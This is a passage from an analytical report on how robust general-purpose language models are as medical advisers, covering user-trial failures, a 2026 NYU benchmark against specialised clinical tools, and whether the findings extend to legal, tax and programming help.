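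A defender of the models could reply that a correct textbook isn't brittle just because a reader misuses it. Someone with gallstones who reads the chapter on indigestion will reach the wrong conclusion, but the chapter on gallstones is still accurate. On this view, the Oxford models had sound knowledge of common conditions, and how users applied it is a separate matter.

The reply is right about knowledge, and it works well for a user who reads clear advice to go to hospital and stays at home. It works less well for most of the other failures, because a textbook gives every reader the same text, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has said so far. The chatbot could also ask for missing details, such as where the pain is. If it discusses only indigestion, the user may never find out that gallstones were a possibility.

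A doctor's conduct is an imperfect standard for a chatbot. Amelung and colleagues point out that a doctor can ask a patient to come back if the symptoms persist, while a chatbot has to send them to someone else. Users also treated the models differently from how they would treat people, sometimes typing single words or changing the subject without explanation. It seems reasonable to demand that a chatbot giving personal medical advice ask for decisive facts and make its recommendation clear. That demand doesn't extend to everything a doctor does, such as expressing sympathy, which some users find offensive from a machine.

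The argument therefore holds for missed questions and confusing answers, but not for every failure that involves a user. Anyone who accepts it should still record failures of diagnosis separately from failures of conversation, so that developers know which to improve.

### General-purpose models against specialised clinical tools

A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* seems at first to support the claim that general-purpose models are robust. A team at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested three general-purpose models and two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. According to heise online's *Medicine*, providers of specialised tools say they have optimised them with medical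 training data or with retrieval, in which the tool looks up sources before it answers.

The general-purpose models outscored the medical AI tools on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4 percent on licensing-exam questions, compared with 89.6 percent for OpenEvidence and 88.4 percent for UpToDate. The differences were larger in open-ended medical conversations.

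| Tool | Score in open-ended conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT | 88.0% |
| Gemini | 79.3% |
| Claude | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on real queries from physicians.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't need medical specialisation to answer medical questions well. The general models' lead across three kinds of question also gives some support to the claim that their answers are robust. The drops in score between tests don't show which model is more robust. Gemini scored 18 points lower in the conversations than on the exam and OpenEvidence scored 27 points lower, but the tests contain different questions and mark them differently, so neither drop measures how a model's performance changes when the same case is presented less tidily. A model can also score in the nineties and still be brittle, as o3-mini may have been on the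 exam questions that Bedi and colleagues altered.

The NYU comparison is even weaker evidence about how general-purpose models compare with narrow automation, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built on language models. Ada, a symptom checker with prewritten questions, is much closer to narrow automation. In the trial by Kopka and colleagues, it improved people's decisions, while the ChatGPT of early 2024 did not. The NYU tests scored the tools' answers rather than anyone's decisions, so they can't show that the tools robustly help doctors or patients.

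Researchers could compare the tools' robustness by giving each one the same cases in several forms, such as clinical notes, patients' own words and versions with one decisive finding changed. Doctors would answer the same cases to show which changes made them harder for everyone. To test whether the tools help people robustly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the tools and measure what those people decided.

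### How far the conclusions apply outside medicine

The same pattern should appear wherever a person has facts that the model's answer depends on, can't easily check that answer, and has to act on it. Someone asking about an eviction notice may not know that the date on it matters, much as the Oxford participant didn't know to mention where the pain was. Legal or tax advice could have the same interaction failures, although the medical trials give no estimate of how often.

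The problem should be smaller where users can test an answer. A programmer can run the code and report the error, while someone wrongly told to rest in a dark room may not learn of the mistake until it is too late. But the tests by Laban and Hayashi, in which models did worse when instructions arrived over several messages, included programming tasks. A user who finds an error therefore can't be sure that the model will correct it.

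Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Woods quotes an account of engineers who let a program lay out the wiring of an integrated circuit. The program leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why it placed the others as it did and has to rethink the whole layout from the beginning.

We can't assume that the effects found in medicine are the same size in other fields. Medicine has an unusually large supply of exam questions and textbooks, so models may be more brittle in subjects with less written material. The balance between the two explanations also changes when a model acts directly, for example by filing a form. This removes one source of interaction failure, because no one has to understand and follow the model's advice, but it also means that no one can catch a brittle judgment before it takes effect.
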